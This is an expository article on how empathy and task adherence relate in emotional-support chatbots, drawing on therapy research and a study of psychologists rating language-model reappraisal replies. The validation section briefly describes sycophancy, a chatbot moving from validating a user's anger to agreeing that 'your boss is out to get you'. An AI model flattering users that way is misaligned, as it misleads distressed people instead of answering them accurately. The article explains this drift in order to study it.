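# Empathy and Task Adherence in Chatbot Responses

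## What comforting and carrying out an intervention each require

The qualities by which researchers judge emotional support chatbots include empathy and task adherence. Empathy here means wording that shows a distressed person understanding and concern. Task adherence means following instructions, which may ask for more than comfort, such as getting people to re-examine a harsh judgement of themselves. A reply can do one without the other. The chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. Growing numbers of people turn to these chatbots for support, as Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. Most research on how empathy and task adherence relate comes from mental health support, so it may not apply to other uses, such as tutoring or customer service.

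### Empathy felt, expressed and perceived

Dictionaries usually define empathy as the ability to understand and share another person's feelings, which covers both knowing that a friend is sad and feeling a little sad too. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) points out that in health care, empathy has mostly come to mean that a nurse or counsellor understands what the patient feels, without feeling it too, and communicates that understanding. For machines, the paper uses the term "artificial empathy", which covers only the system's outward behaviour.

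Expressed empathy is wording that shows understanding of, and concern for, what the person feels. Perceived empathy is how much a reader or user thinks a reply makes the person feel understood, cared for and valued. Ratings of chatbots measure only these two. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether the program felt anything, or whether it understood the person as a friend would.

People can also feel empathy without expressing it well. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 adults offer support to a language model that played someone in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. A language model acting as a judge then scored the participants' messages. How empathic participants said they were by nature explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. After the conversations, 87% reported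 that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but by the judge's scores, 9% had done so effectively. The judge's strictness could explain that gap, but would not on its own explain why people who reported more empathy scored no better. The judge's scores also tracked the preferences of human raters fairly closely.

Expressed and perceived empathy also differ, because readers' beliefs about who wrote a text affect how empathetic they find it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took medical questions from an online forum, with answers by physicians and by ChatGPT, and varied what they told readers about who had written each answer. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when labelled as a physician's and 3.30 when labelled as a chatbot's. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 and 2.33 under the same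 labels. Both the wording and the label affected ratings, but the wording had the larger effect. In nine studies with 6,282 people, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, also found that labelling replies as AI-written lowered their empathy ratings. Ratings fell even when participants only suspected that a supposedly human helper had used AI.

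### Validation and interventions

Validation is telling a person that their feeling makes sense. It can be minimal. In *The who and what of validation*, Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) validated students in a laboratory by showing them a message that 90% of others had reported the same emotion. The message did not address what caused the emotion or who was in the right. Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* warns clinicians against the common mistakes of treating validation as agreeing with whatever the client says or as simply trying to make the client feel better. A chatbot that goes from "anyone would be angry" to "yes, your boss is out to get you" has moved from validation to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the response less accurate or useful.

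Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) is a treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour in which therapists deliberately pair validation with pressure to change. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes how the therapist shows the patient that a reaction makes sense given their history and present situation. The therapist also teaches a skill called "check the facts", for people who reason that if they are angry, someone must have wronged them.

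An intervention is a defined procedure meant to change how a person thinks, feels or acts. Two examples are checking the facts and cognitive reappraisal, which changes an emotion by changing how a person interprets the situation behind it. Reappraisal rests on the theory that events do not produce emotions directly. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, illustrate this with two people after a breakup. Andy thinks it was his own fault and feels guilty, while Betty thinks her partner treated her unfairly and feels angry. Sympathy for Andy's guilt does not change his belief that he was at fault, so a helper who wants to ease the guilt has to work on that belief, perhaps by pointing out that a relationship takes effort from both partners.

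Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) builds such steps into a structured treatment in which a person identifies and tests unhelpful thoughts and changes behaviour. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, describe how a chatbot might help with a CBT worksheet. In their example, a patient testing the thought "I'm unlovable" writes, as evidence for it, that they have always felt this way. The chatbot reminds the patient that evidence means facts that would stand up in court, and asks for some.

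Exposure therapy is more demanding. The person stays with a feared memory or situation until they learn that they can bear the distress. Comfort at the wrong moment can undo the treatment. For example, a helper who encourages someone with a fear of lifts to get out as soon as their heart starts pounding is being kind, but also ends the exercise. Stade and colleagues observe that popular anxiety apps rarely include exposure, although it has strong support as a treatment for anxiety. They suspect that developers expect users to dislike it, or worry about the legal risk when an exercise raises anxiety in the short term.

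### Adherence, competence and completion

Researchers who study therapists had terms for these requirements long before chatbots arrived, but they did not all use the same ones. In *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, Fairburn and Cooper (2011) explain the main distinction through surgery, where adherence is choosing the right operation and competence is performing it skilfully. For a chatbot, task adherence is how closely a reply follows the steps in its instructions, and competence is how skilfully it carries them out and fits them to the person. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a chatbot can take the prescribed step of asking an exhausted user to list the evidence for and against a belief, but ask so mechanically that the user closes the app.

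Fidelity means delivering a treatment as designed. Fairburn and Cooper use the term to cover both adherence and competence. Stade and colleagues also include whether the patient understood the treatment and took part in it, while in some trials the term means little more than a completed checklist. Two fidelity scores may therefore measure quite different things.

Fairburn and Cooper would drop the distinction between adherence and competence in routine care and speak of therapy quality instead, because what matters there is "doing the right things well". That is surely right for patients, but it loses information that is useful to someone repairing a chatbot. A system that skips a step may need different instructions or training, while one that carries out the step clumsily may need better examples.

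The word "adherence" is also confusing because, in research on digital mental health, it often describes the user rather than the chatbot. *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* (Smith, Ward and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies usually use it to mean that people got through a preset amount of the programme, such as a number of modules, which would be clearer if called "completion". *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* gives a median adherence of about 71% on that definition. A single paper may measure both what users complete and what therapists deliver. *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* reports a trial that used "adherence" for the number of sessions patients attended, "fidelity" for the therapists' own checklist of the components they had delivered, and "competence" for an expert's rating of the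 therapists' skill. A user may complete every module even if the chatbot never delivered the treatment, and all users may leave after a day even if the chatbot followed its instructions exactly.

### Who gives the instructions

Task adherence can mean following instructions from any of several parties. The developer trains the model and gives it general rules, some of them published. The operator, the company or clinician who deploys the chatbot, writes standing instructions that apply to every conversation and that users often never see. The user makes requests during the conversation. The operator's instructions may also include steps copied from a treatment manual, written by someone who did not work on the software.

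Stade and colleagues want clinicians to help write and test the standing instructions, and advise engineers against working from manuals alone. A manual sets out the steps, but it does not explain how to apply them to a particular person or how to handle the unexpected. The operator's and user's instructions can also conflict. If the operator asks for reappraisal and the user writes "please just listen", a purely comforting reply follows only the user's instruction, and a rater has to decide whose instruction counts before scoring adherence.

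Following a treatment step is a form of instruction following, but it is harder to check than a word limit. When Gueorguieva and colleagues told language models to keep their supportive replies to 150 words, a word count was enough to show that GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234. Under the instruction Zhan and colleagues wrote for self-blame, a reply should tell someone who worries over things outside their responsibility that they may be less responsible than they think. It should give someone who behaved badly and feels no responsibility a kind but objective push to accept more. In both cases, the guidance should be realistic and specific. To score a reply, a rater must first decide which kind of person wrote the message, using only that person's account, and then judge whether the reply gives that guidance or only alludes to it.

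Experts find it difficult to rate adherence and empathy consistently. Zhan and colleagues trained psychologists to score the two on separate scales and still got only moderate agreement on either. Ratings of whole therapy sessions have had similar problems. Fairburn and Cooper found that researchers had struggled to define what they wanted to rate, that raters agreed less than they should, and that nobody had shown that the pass marks separated adequate sessions from inadequate ones. They also noted that the standard CBT scales mostly reward a general style of working. A session can score well on style without including the procedures that treat the patient's particular disorder.

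### One message, three replies

Suppose that a user writes: "We missed the launch, the client walked away, and it was all my fault." The operator's standing instruction is to help users reconsider whether they deserve the blame they put on themselves. In the replies below, italics mark the words that comfort and bold type marks the words that invite reappraisal. This one only comforts:

> *I'm so sorry. Missing the launch and then losing the client is a lot to take in at once. Anyone would feel awful. I'm here if you want to talk about it.*

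Gueorguieva and colleagues label such replies phrase by phrase. By their categories, this one contains an expression of the helper's own feeling, a paraphrase, a validation, and an offer of help. Language models readily produce much of this. When the researchers gave three models of the GPT-4o generation 1,000 posts from people seeking support, each model paraphrased in at least 95% of its replies and validated in at least 89%. But nothing in the reply addresses the claim "it was all my fault", so the user may feel better for an hour and still believe it as firmly as before.

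The next reply only reappraises:

> **A missed launch usually has several causes. Write down the ones you know of, including who set the date and who approved the plan. Mark those you could have controlled. How much of the blame is left?**

This response follows the instruction and is honest, because it leaves open the possibility that the user is partly to blame. But it reads like a form and doesn't acknowledge that the user is upset.

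A reply can do both:

> *Missing the launch and then losing the client is a lot to take in at once, and it makes sense that you feel awful.* **"All my fault" covers a great deal, though. Who else had a say in the date and the plan? Some of it may turn out to be yours,** *and that can be hard to look at.* **Which part would you say it was?**

Small changes would spoil the reply, which validates the user's feeling. Had the chatbot written "it makes sense that you blame yourself", the user could fairly take that as agreement that they were to blame. "It wasn't your fault" would also spoil the reply, because the chatbot has read only one sentence about the project and doesn't know whose fault it was. The line sounds warm and resembles reappraisal, for which Gueorguieva and colleagues give the example "that was out of your control". But it gives the user a new verdict when the instruction was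 to help them reconsider their own. A rater judging competence should not pass the line, though one who only ticks off steps might.

The combined reply is also the longest of the three, so if the operator has set a tight word limit, the chatbot may have to shorten either the comfort or the reappraisal to fit. The reply only begins the intervention, because the user still has to answer the questions, and much depends on what the chatbot does with the answers.

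### Opposed, independent or mutually supporting

The example shows that one reply can have both qualities, but not how they usually relate. They could be opposed, so that making a chatbot warmer leads it to drop the intervention and holding it to a protocol makes it cold. They could be independent, so that a developer can improve either without monitoring the other. Or they could support each other, as dialectical behaviour therapists assume when they treat finding what is valid in a behaviour as a precondition for changing it. The relationship may well depend on the intervention (exposure leaves less room for soothing than reappraisal does), the stage of the conversation, what the user came for, and how the developer trained the model.

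Whether carrying out an intervention raises or lowers a reply's empathy score may also depend on how the study measures empathy. Gueorguieva and colleagues count reappraisal as one of ten ways of expressing empathy, so a reply that follows an instruction to use reappraisal also gains points for empathy. Kumar and colleagues subtract points for unsolicited advice. On their scale, the reply that told the user to write down the causes and mark the controllable ones could lose points for empathy because it did what the operator asked.

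## Research on human helpers: comfort, technique and recovery

Psychologists were studying how comfort relates to technique, in friends and in therapists, before chatbots existed. Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium, proposed that the two have different effects. In his account, a comforting listener brings closeness and brief relief, but people must see an upsetting event differently to recover from it. A listener can help by offering another view of the event.

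### Relief and recovery

People talk to someone about 80 to 95% of emotional events, and most believe that talking relieves the emotion. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, found little support for this belief in earlier research. How much people had talked about an episode did not consistently predict how much its emotional impact had faded, and episodes they had kept secret upset them no more than those they had shared. Yet people who had talked reported that it had helped them.

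Rimé's theory accounts for both findings. An event upsets people when it blocks something they want or contradicts their expectations of the world. The memory can still upset them as long as they hold on to the blocked goal, the contradicted expectation or their first interpretation of the event. Andy, who blames himself for his breakup in Zhan and colleagues' example, could tell ten friends about it and feel guilty each time, because he would be repeating the same interpretation. Sympathy meets a different need, the need for closeness and care. It calms distressed people, but Rimé expected the calm to wear off within hours and the wish to talk to return. People mistake the relief for recovery, so they keep believing that venting works.

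Listeners in everyday conversations seldom offer more than sympathy. Soon after an event, when people talk about it most, they are attached to their own view of it. They mostly say they talk to get support and comfort, and listeners provide both. The more intense the story, the less listeners say and the more they touch and console the speaker.

To test the theory, Nils and Rimé had 89 psychology students each bring a friend, partner or sibling to the laboratory. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film in which two teenage girls described being forced into prostitution as children, followed by hidden-camera footage of cruelty at livestock markets and scenes from Nazi concentration camps. Meanwhile, the student read instructions for a five- to ten-minute conversation about the film. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to four conditions. Some students had to listen with empathy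 and show sympathy, and others had to stay neutral and detached. Within each group, some also had to offer a positive perspective, for example that such pictures had helped bring about tougher laws and the closure of the markets, and that people also develop vaccines and help the homeless. The rest had to keep their opinions to themselves. The guests rated their reactions after the conversation, and again two days later after a second viewing.

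| Average rating by the guests | Empathy and reframing | Empathy only | Reframing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, just after talking (1–10) | 6.50 | 7.55 | 5.82 | 6.65 |
| Upset by the film, two days later (1–10) | 6.09 | 7.15 | 5.30 | 7.02 |
| Closeness to the listener, just after talking (1–7) | 6.43 | 6.50 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
| Benefit of the conversation, two days later (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.47 | 4.23 | 3.70 |

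Guests whose listener had reframed the film were less upset straight afterwards (6.17 against 7.10), and the gap was wider two days later (5.70 against 7.08). Empathy at first left guests more upset than a neutral listener did (7.01 against 6.23), but this difference had disappeared by the second viewing. Empathy also made guests feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but only on the first day.

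The ratings of benefit are the most awkward result for anyone who relies on user feedback. Guests tended to rate an empathic conversation as more beneficial, although this difference could have been due to chance. Reframing helped guests but had no detectable effect on their ratings, even though one of the three items asked whether the conversation had given them a different perspective. If chatbot users are similar, their satisfaction will reflect the comfort more than the intervention.

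Guests who got both empathy and reframing had the closeness and most of the recovery, so comfort did not appear to block reappraisal. But with only about 20 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate conflict between the two. It also did not test reframing without validation. Students in the "reframing only" condition had to stay detached, but they were still instructed to insist that the guest's emotions were normal and legitimate. The only check on how well the listeners kept to their roles was the participants' own ratings. A film about other people's suffering is also easier to reconsider than the loss of one's own job. Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may suit the period just after an event, and reframing a later one, when people are more ready to change their minds.

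Other experiments give stronger evidence that reframing helps than that talking alone does nothing. Nils and Rimé describe an earlier experiment, from 2004, in which Lepore and colleagues had people talk about a film to a listener who either challenged or validated their view. Only those with a challenging listener recovered better than people who had not talked. But in two older film experiments, people who had simply talked also coped better with a second viewing. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review of research on memory and emotion, describes a similar result for people's own bad memories.

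Those memories lost some of their force after people told them to a listener who responded, but not after they told the same story alone. The listeners may have offered other ways of seeing the event, so this result does not rule out Rimé's explanation.

Two further experiments had mixed results. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, people who reappraised an event while disclosing it reported less negative emotion than people who disclosed their feelings. The effect of the support message they then received depended on the kind of disclosure. *Inter-brain coupling tracks emotional co-regulation*, a small study, reports that reframing during a conversation did little for the speaker's mood. The researchers suspect that the conversations were too short, and they measured mood only straight afterwards.

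### Which qualities of therapists predict recovery

Research on psychotherapy relies mostly on correlations, because it would be hard to justify giving depressed patients a deliberately cold therapist for three months. Raters score the therapist's empathy or technique, and researchers check whether patients with higher-scoring therapists improve more. A correlation of 0 means the score does not predict improvement at all, and 1 means it predicts improvement perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that is associated with the score.

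Elliott, Bohart and colleagues note in *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (2018) that psychologists have long thought a therapist's empathy helps clients change. In an earlier meta-analysis (2011), they pooled the results of many studies and found an average correlation of .31 between empathy and outcome, equivalent to about 10% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation was about the same across schools of therapy.

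Technique seems to predict outcomes much more weakly. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies and found average correlations with outcome of .02 for adherence and .07 for competence, neither reliably different from zero. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies. It separated ordinary analyses from those that group patients by therapist, which account for some therapists getting better results than others whatever they are treating.

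| What raters scored | Meta-analysis | Samples | Average correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Elliott and colleagues | 59 | .31 |
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 32 | .02 |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 37 ordinary, 8 grouped by therapist | .06 and .04 |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 17 | .07 |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 32 ordinary, 7 grouped by therapist | .17 and .03 |
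| Integrity | Power and colleagues | 4 ordinary, 3 grouped by therapist | .15 and .23 |

Power and colleagues use "integrity", another word for fidelity, to mean adherence and competence together, plus evidence that the therapist was not mixing in another treatment. Integrity predicted outcome in both kinds of analysis, which suggests that adherence and competence may matter more together than either does alone. But this result comes from seven samples, and the studies defined integrity in different ways. Competence predicted outcome only in the ordinary analyses, so part of its apparent effect may come from therapists being good in ways that have little to do with the technique.

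The figure for empathy also needs care, because it does not apply to every sign of empathy. Counsellors often use reflections, restating what the client seems to mean. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the presence of reflections and how well the session or treatment went. They argue that the effect of reflections depends on timing, delivery and adjustment to the client's reaction. This matters for chatbots, which paraphrase in nearly every supportive reply. Counting those paraphrases measures expressed empathy but does not show whether it helped.

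### Why a near-zero correlation does not make technique useless

Most of the therapists in these studies worked in clinical trials or were in training. Trials use extra training, supervision and checks on recordings to make therapists deliver the treatment in the same way. As Power and colleagues point out, adherence then varies little, so it is hard to detect any effect on outcomes. Similarly, if every patient takes between 95 and 100 milligrams of a drug that works, the dose will not predict who recovers. A trial like this also would not show what happens to patients who do not take the drug, who are comparable to users of a chatbot that offers comfort but leaves out the reappraisal.

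Therapists also adjust to their patients. Stiles and colleagues (1998), in *Responsiveness in psychotherapy*, offer this as a reason why research so often fails to confirm the importance of things practitioners consider obviously important. Suppose each use of a technique lowers a patient's depression score by two points. One patient would have improved by 12 points anyway, gets the technique twice, and improves by 16. Another would have improved by only 4 and struggles, so the therapist uses it six times, and this patient also improves by 16. The technique helped both patients, but a researcher comparing them would see no difference in outcome, even though one received the technique three times as often.

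A patient's progress can also affect how the therapist behaves. A patient who is getting better may do the homework and let the therapist get through the manual, which makes adherence look more useful than it is. If the patient is stuck, the therapist may respond with more technique, which makes adherence look harmful. The figure for empathy has the same problem, because it is easier to be warm towards someone who is recovering, and that person may judge the therapist more kindly.

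There is evidence that a stronger therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist, helps patients improve, and that improvement strengthens the alliance. *Ten generic competences to improve outcomes of cognitive behaviour therapy* (Wade and Waller, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies of eating disorder treatment. Patients who improved early went on to have a stronger alliance, and patients with a stronger alliance went on to improve more. Both effects were small and of similar size.

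Averages also hide differences between treatments. In Power and colleagues' analysis, competence predicted outcome most strongly in cognitive therapy and in treating anxiety, but in addiction treatment, more competent delivery was associated with slightly worse results. They suggest that competence may matter more in CBT because the therapist has the harder task of helping a patient test a belief while staying collaborative and empathic. However, raters scored only about a third of the sessions in the studies on average, which is limited evidence for judging any treatment.

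All of this shows that technique could matter a great deal despite the near-zero average. It does not show that it does.

### Common factors and specific techniques

Psychotherapists have argued for decades about how much technique matters. Supporters of the common-factors position hold that therapies work mainly through what they share, such as empathy and a good alliance between therapist and client. Opponents argue that particular procedures treat particular problems.

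Supporters of the common-factors view can cite correlations. *Treatment adherence*, a paper on therapists' flexibility, quotes Imel and Wampold's argument that if an ingredient is critical, patients should do better when their therapist sticks more closely to the protocol. On average, closer adherence is not associated with better outcomes in adult patients. The alliance, by contrast, predicts outcome across many kinds of therapy. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) drew on 295 studies and more than 30,000 patients.

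Component studies offer a more direct test by comparing a full treatment with a version that has one ingredient more or less. *Where are the specific ingredients* cites a study that separated CBT for depression into its components to find which ones produced its effects. Ahn and Wampold pooled such studies in 2001 and found that treatments with more components did no better than those with fewer. They concluded that common factors account for the change, as Bell, Marcus and Goodlad recount in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*. The broader claim that all psychotherapies work equally well is called the "Dodo bird verdict", and *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (Sanders, 2026) describes it as still controversial.

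Defenders of specific techniques can reasonably reply that removing one component from a treatment leaves others that may be enough, and that small differences between two active treatments are hard to detect without very large trials. The alliance also correlates only modestly with outcomes. Waller and Turner (2016), in *Therapist drift redux*, cite average correlations of .22 and .26 from two older meta-analyses, which they put at 5 to 6% of the variation in outcomes. For CBT, Power and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of seven studies in which competence correlated .38 with improvement in depression, which is higher than Elliott and colleagues' pooled correlation for empathy. Nils and Rimé's experiment also supports specific techniques. They assigned reframing at random, so participants' progress could not have affected how much of it they received, though the participants were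 not patients and had only one conversation.

The alliance is also a poor measure of comfort. Most researchers define it as agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks, and a personal bond, so two of its three parts concern the work. If a patient liked the therapist but the two had not agreed on what to do, the alliance would be weak. So even the best evidence for common factors gives little support to a chatbot that only comforts. Castonguay (2000) takes common factors seriously but thinks it naive to treat every kind of problem with them alone. He points out that they always take a specific form within a particular approach, and that therapists often combine them with methods unique to that approach.

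### Pressing on and backing off

*Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) bears on what happens when a patient does not want the technique. The study followed 30 depressed patients who received cognitive therapy, half of them with medication as well. In parts of one session from the first half of each patient's treatment, coders counted how often the therapist linked one part of the patient's inner life or behaviour to another, as in "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." Such links are central to the cognitive therapy rationale. Other coders rated the therapeutic alliance.

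Patients with a better alliance were less depressed at the end of treatment. Patients whose therapists made more of these links were more depressed on one of the two depression measures, with a correlation of .44. After the researchers accounted for the alliance, the links no longer reliably predicted outcome. They then read the 15 sessions with the most links to find out what had gone wrong.

In nine of these sessions the alliance was below average, and the therapists had tried to repair it by applying more of the treatment. One patient had seen her husband driving with another woman and was very upset and wanted to talk about it. The therapist kept returning to the model, in which situations lead to thoughts and thoughts lead to emotions, and to how her thoughts about his unfaithfulness contributed to her sadness and rage. When she insisted that her feelings were justified and refused the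 exercise, the therapist explained the model again. In two other sessions, therapists treated a patient's hostility or reluctance as another symptom of distorted thinking.

In the six sessions with a good alliance, therapists challenged their patients' beliefs just as actively, and patients often disagreed with them. They disagreed about whether a thought was true, which the exercise is meant to examine, rather than whether the exercise was worth doing. In five of the six, therapists also discussed what patients could do about problems such as a troubled marriage.

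A correlation in 30 patients cannot show that pressing the rationale made anyone worse, since therapists may have pressed harder because the patient was already doing badly. A test of whether the links did more harm when the alliance was poor found no reliable effect, though the sample was probably too small to show one. For chatbots, the most important detail is that the therapists were following their manual, which told them to meet opposition by challenging the patient's distorted views of the therapy. A rater scoring adherence could have given the session about the husband a perfect score. Castonguay's group later added procedures for repairing the relationship to the treatment, and *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Schut and colleagues, 2004) reported a preliminary test of this version.

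Therapists can also fail by yielding too soon. Waller and Turner use the term "therapist drift" for cases where therapists have the training and means to deliver a treatment properly but don't. Their main example is exposure therapy, which therapists use rarely and often timidly, although patients seem to view it more favourably than therapists do. In one experiment they describe, clinicians who had learned more about its possible bad effects made the exercises easier and calmed the patient when they should not have. In surveys, more anxious therapists were less likely to ask patients with eating disorders to keep food diaries or eat at set times.

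Waller and Turner explain drift through the therapist's own feelings. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a "spun-glass theory of the mind", the belief that patients are so fragile that a demand might break them. A therapist who believes this becomes anxious when the patient does and eases the demand, which makes them both feel better. The treatment has stopped, but both may think the session went well. Much of the evidence comes from therapists' self-reports or their responses to imaginary cases, so it shows that therapists avoid demanding steps more clearly than it shows how much patients lose as a result. A motive found in therapists also does not explain why a chatbot drops the same steps, although the resulting conversation may look much the same.

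The therapist who lectured a betrayed wife and the one who calls off an exposure exercise seem to need opposite advice. Wade and Waller recommend "firm empathy", in which the therapist starts work on change in the first session, without waiting for the patient's trust, and acknowledges that change will be hard and frightening. They also prefer adapting a protocol skilfully to following it rigidly, so being firm does not mean repeating an explanation the patient has already rejected. A patient who accepts an exercise but finds it frightening needs help to stay with it, while one who thinks it misses the point needs the therapist to listen to the objection first. A therapist can easily mistake one for the other, and a chatbot with only a line or two of text to go on probably will too.

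### Empathy as part of the technique

Motivational interviewing makes empathy part of the procedure. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed this counselling method for people who are ambivalent about a change, such as drinking less. The counsellor avoids arguing for change, since that invites the client to argue against it, but listens for the client's own reasons to change, known as "change talk", and reflects them back so that the client says more about them.

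Suppose a client says, "I've been late for work twice this month, but a drink is how I unwind." The counsellor might answer, "Being late like that bothers you." This empathic reflection is also the intervention, because it responds to the half of the sentence that favours change. Without the empathy, there would be no technique to deliver. The counsellor could show just as much understanding by answering, "After a day like yours, you need some way to switch off," but that would respond to the client's reason to go on drinking.

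Raters can distinguish these answers using the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), a scale for rating counsellors. In its fourth version, they score a stretch of conversation from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Empathy and partnership make up the relational score. The technical score combines how well the counsellor encourages change talk with how well they avoid strengthening the client's arguments for staying the same. A counsellor who kept giving answers like the one about switching off could get a high relational score and a low technical one.

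It is less certain whether reflecting the half of a person's sentence that favors change makes them change. In Elliott and colleagues' analysis, reflections of change talk did somewhat better than reflections in general, but the result was not statistically significant.

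## Expert ratings of single replies

Researchers can give one language model several sets of instructions and compare its replies to the same message, whereas assigning patients to a cold therapist would be unethical. Zhan and colleagues did this with language models in 2024. Psychologists scored each reply for empathy and, separately, for how well it carried out the reappraisal described in the instructions. Developers have long since replaced the models, which date from 2023, so the scores don't show what chatbots can do now. The rating scheme is still useful, as are the examples of replies that scored well on one scale and badly on the other.

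### Six judgements and a principle for each

Psychologists call a person's interpretation of a situation an appraisal. A review listed 47 dimensions of appraisal, and Zhan and colleagues picked six that cover a wide range of everyday troubles. For each of the six, psychologists wrote a short set of principles for a model to follow.

| Dimension | What the person is judging | What a reply should do |
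|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Whether they caused the situation | Ease blame they don't deserve, or kindly encourage them to accept blame they have avoided |
| Problem-focused coping | Whether they can deal with the consequences | Break the part they control into steps, like a to-do list, and suggest help from friends or family |
| Attention | Whether the situation needs more of their attention | Have them ask if it is worth the attention and, if not, turn to something easier |
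| Emotion-focused coping | Whether they can bear the consequences emotionally | Have them identify what upsets them, find ways to reduce the feeling, and avoid what triggers it |
| Control | Whether they can control what is happening | Judge how much control they have, then guide them to act, get help or take a break |
| Values | Whether the situation fits their values | Acknowledge the values, and suggest other people's perspectives where there is a conflict |

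These principles do not come from a treatment manual, and some are debatable. Avoiding triggers may help someone get through a bad evening, but for a person with an anxiety disorder it is the opposite of exposure therapy. A quarter of the posts in the study came from an anxiety forum. A high score for alignment, the study's term for task adherence, therefore means only that the reply followed the principle, whether or not the principle suited the person.

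### Two methods of prompting

In the first method, the model received a post, a request to help the writer reappraise the situation, and the principles for one dimension. It wrote a separate reply for each dimension.

The second method built a single reply one dimension at a time. The model first wrote a reply for one dimension. The researchers then cleared its memory, gave it the post, the reply and the principles for the next dimension, and asked it to apply those principles while changing the reply as little as possible. They repeated this until they had covered all six dimensions.

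For example, GPT-4 Turbo replied to a post from someone whose anxiety had grown worse over two years of therapy, as they realised how chaotic their childhood had been. The final reply tells them that they are not to blame for their childhood (responsibility) and should consider whether these topics deserve their energy now (attention). It also tells them to break what they can control into steps, get support from loved ones and celebrate each step (problem-focused coping). All of this advice comes from the principles, but it is a lot for an anxious person to take in from one paragraph.

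The researchers also varied the prompts. In some conditions, the model received the principles. In others, it received no principles but first had to identify the writer's appraisal, for example by rating from 1 to 9 how responsible the writer felt and explaining why. A third set of conditions combined the two. The two baselines were a plain request to help the writer reappraise the situation and a version in which the model repeatedly revised its reply without guidance. Every prompt asked for a brief reply.

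This made eight conditions for each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and two much smaller models that anyone could download, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B.

### Why empathy has its own scale

The psychologists gave each reply four ratings:

- **Alignment**, from 1 to 10: how well the reply followed the principles for the assigned dimension.
- **Empathy**, from 1 to 5: perceived empathy, which the psychologists judged on the writer's behalf.
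- **Harm**, yes or no: whether it contained anything unethical or harmful.
- **Factual consistency**, with three levels: whether it matched what the post said.

Zhan and colleagues scored the first two separately because a reply can follow the principles perfectly without seeming empathic, and a highly empathic reply may do hardly any reappraisal, for example if it only comforts the writer.

Their guidance for raters suggests that they met this problem in practice. When one rater asked what to do about replies that were accurate but insensitively worded, the researchers said they had added a separate criterion for empathy. They warned that accuracy and empathy could be hard to tell apart in replies "coated" with empathic phrases, and advised raters to disregard those phrases and check whether the reply still addressed the reappraisal.

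Another rater asked about a reply that repeats the standards from its prompt but ignores the post. The researchers answered that following the standards was useless unless the reply also suited the post. That is sensible, but it means the alignment score combines task adherence with competence. A low score could mean that the model skipped the step or that it carried out the step too generically.

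### What the psychologists scored

The researchers collected 400 posts from Reddit forums on anxiety, anger, parenting and Covid-19. The psychologists rated replies to 22 of them: 184 from the models, 20 written by a doctoral student in psychology on the research team as examples of good reappraisal, and 21 of the most popular comments from Reddit users.

The four raters were freelancers with a master's degree or doctorate in psychology. After training on examples, two of them scored each reply. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.453 for alignment and 0.400 for empathy. Small differences between conditions could therefore depend on who did the rating.

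Subtracting 1 from each score, then dividing by 9 for alignment and by 4 for empathy, puts both scales on a range from 0 to 1 so they can be compared.

| Who wrote the replies, and how | Alignment (1–10) | Empathy (1–5) | Alignment (0–1) | Empathy (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain request | 3.88 | 3.31 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, identifying appraisals, repeated revision | 5.06 | 4.06 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
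| GPT-4 Turbo, principles, repeated revision | 7.81 | 3.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, appraisals and principles, repeated revision | 8.31 | 4.25 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, plain request | 4.36 | 2.86 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B, appraisals and principles, one dimension at a time | 6.71 | 2.79 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B, principles, repeated revision | 7.43 | 3.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Doctoral student | 5.79 | 3.79 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
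| Popular Reddit comments | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

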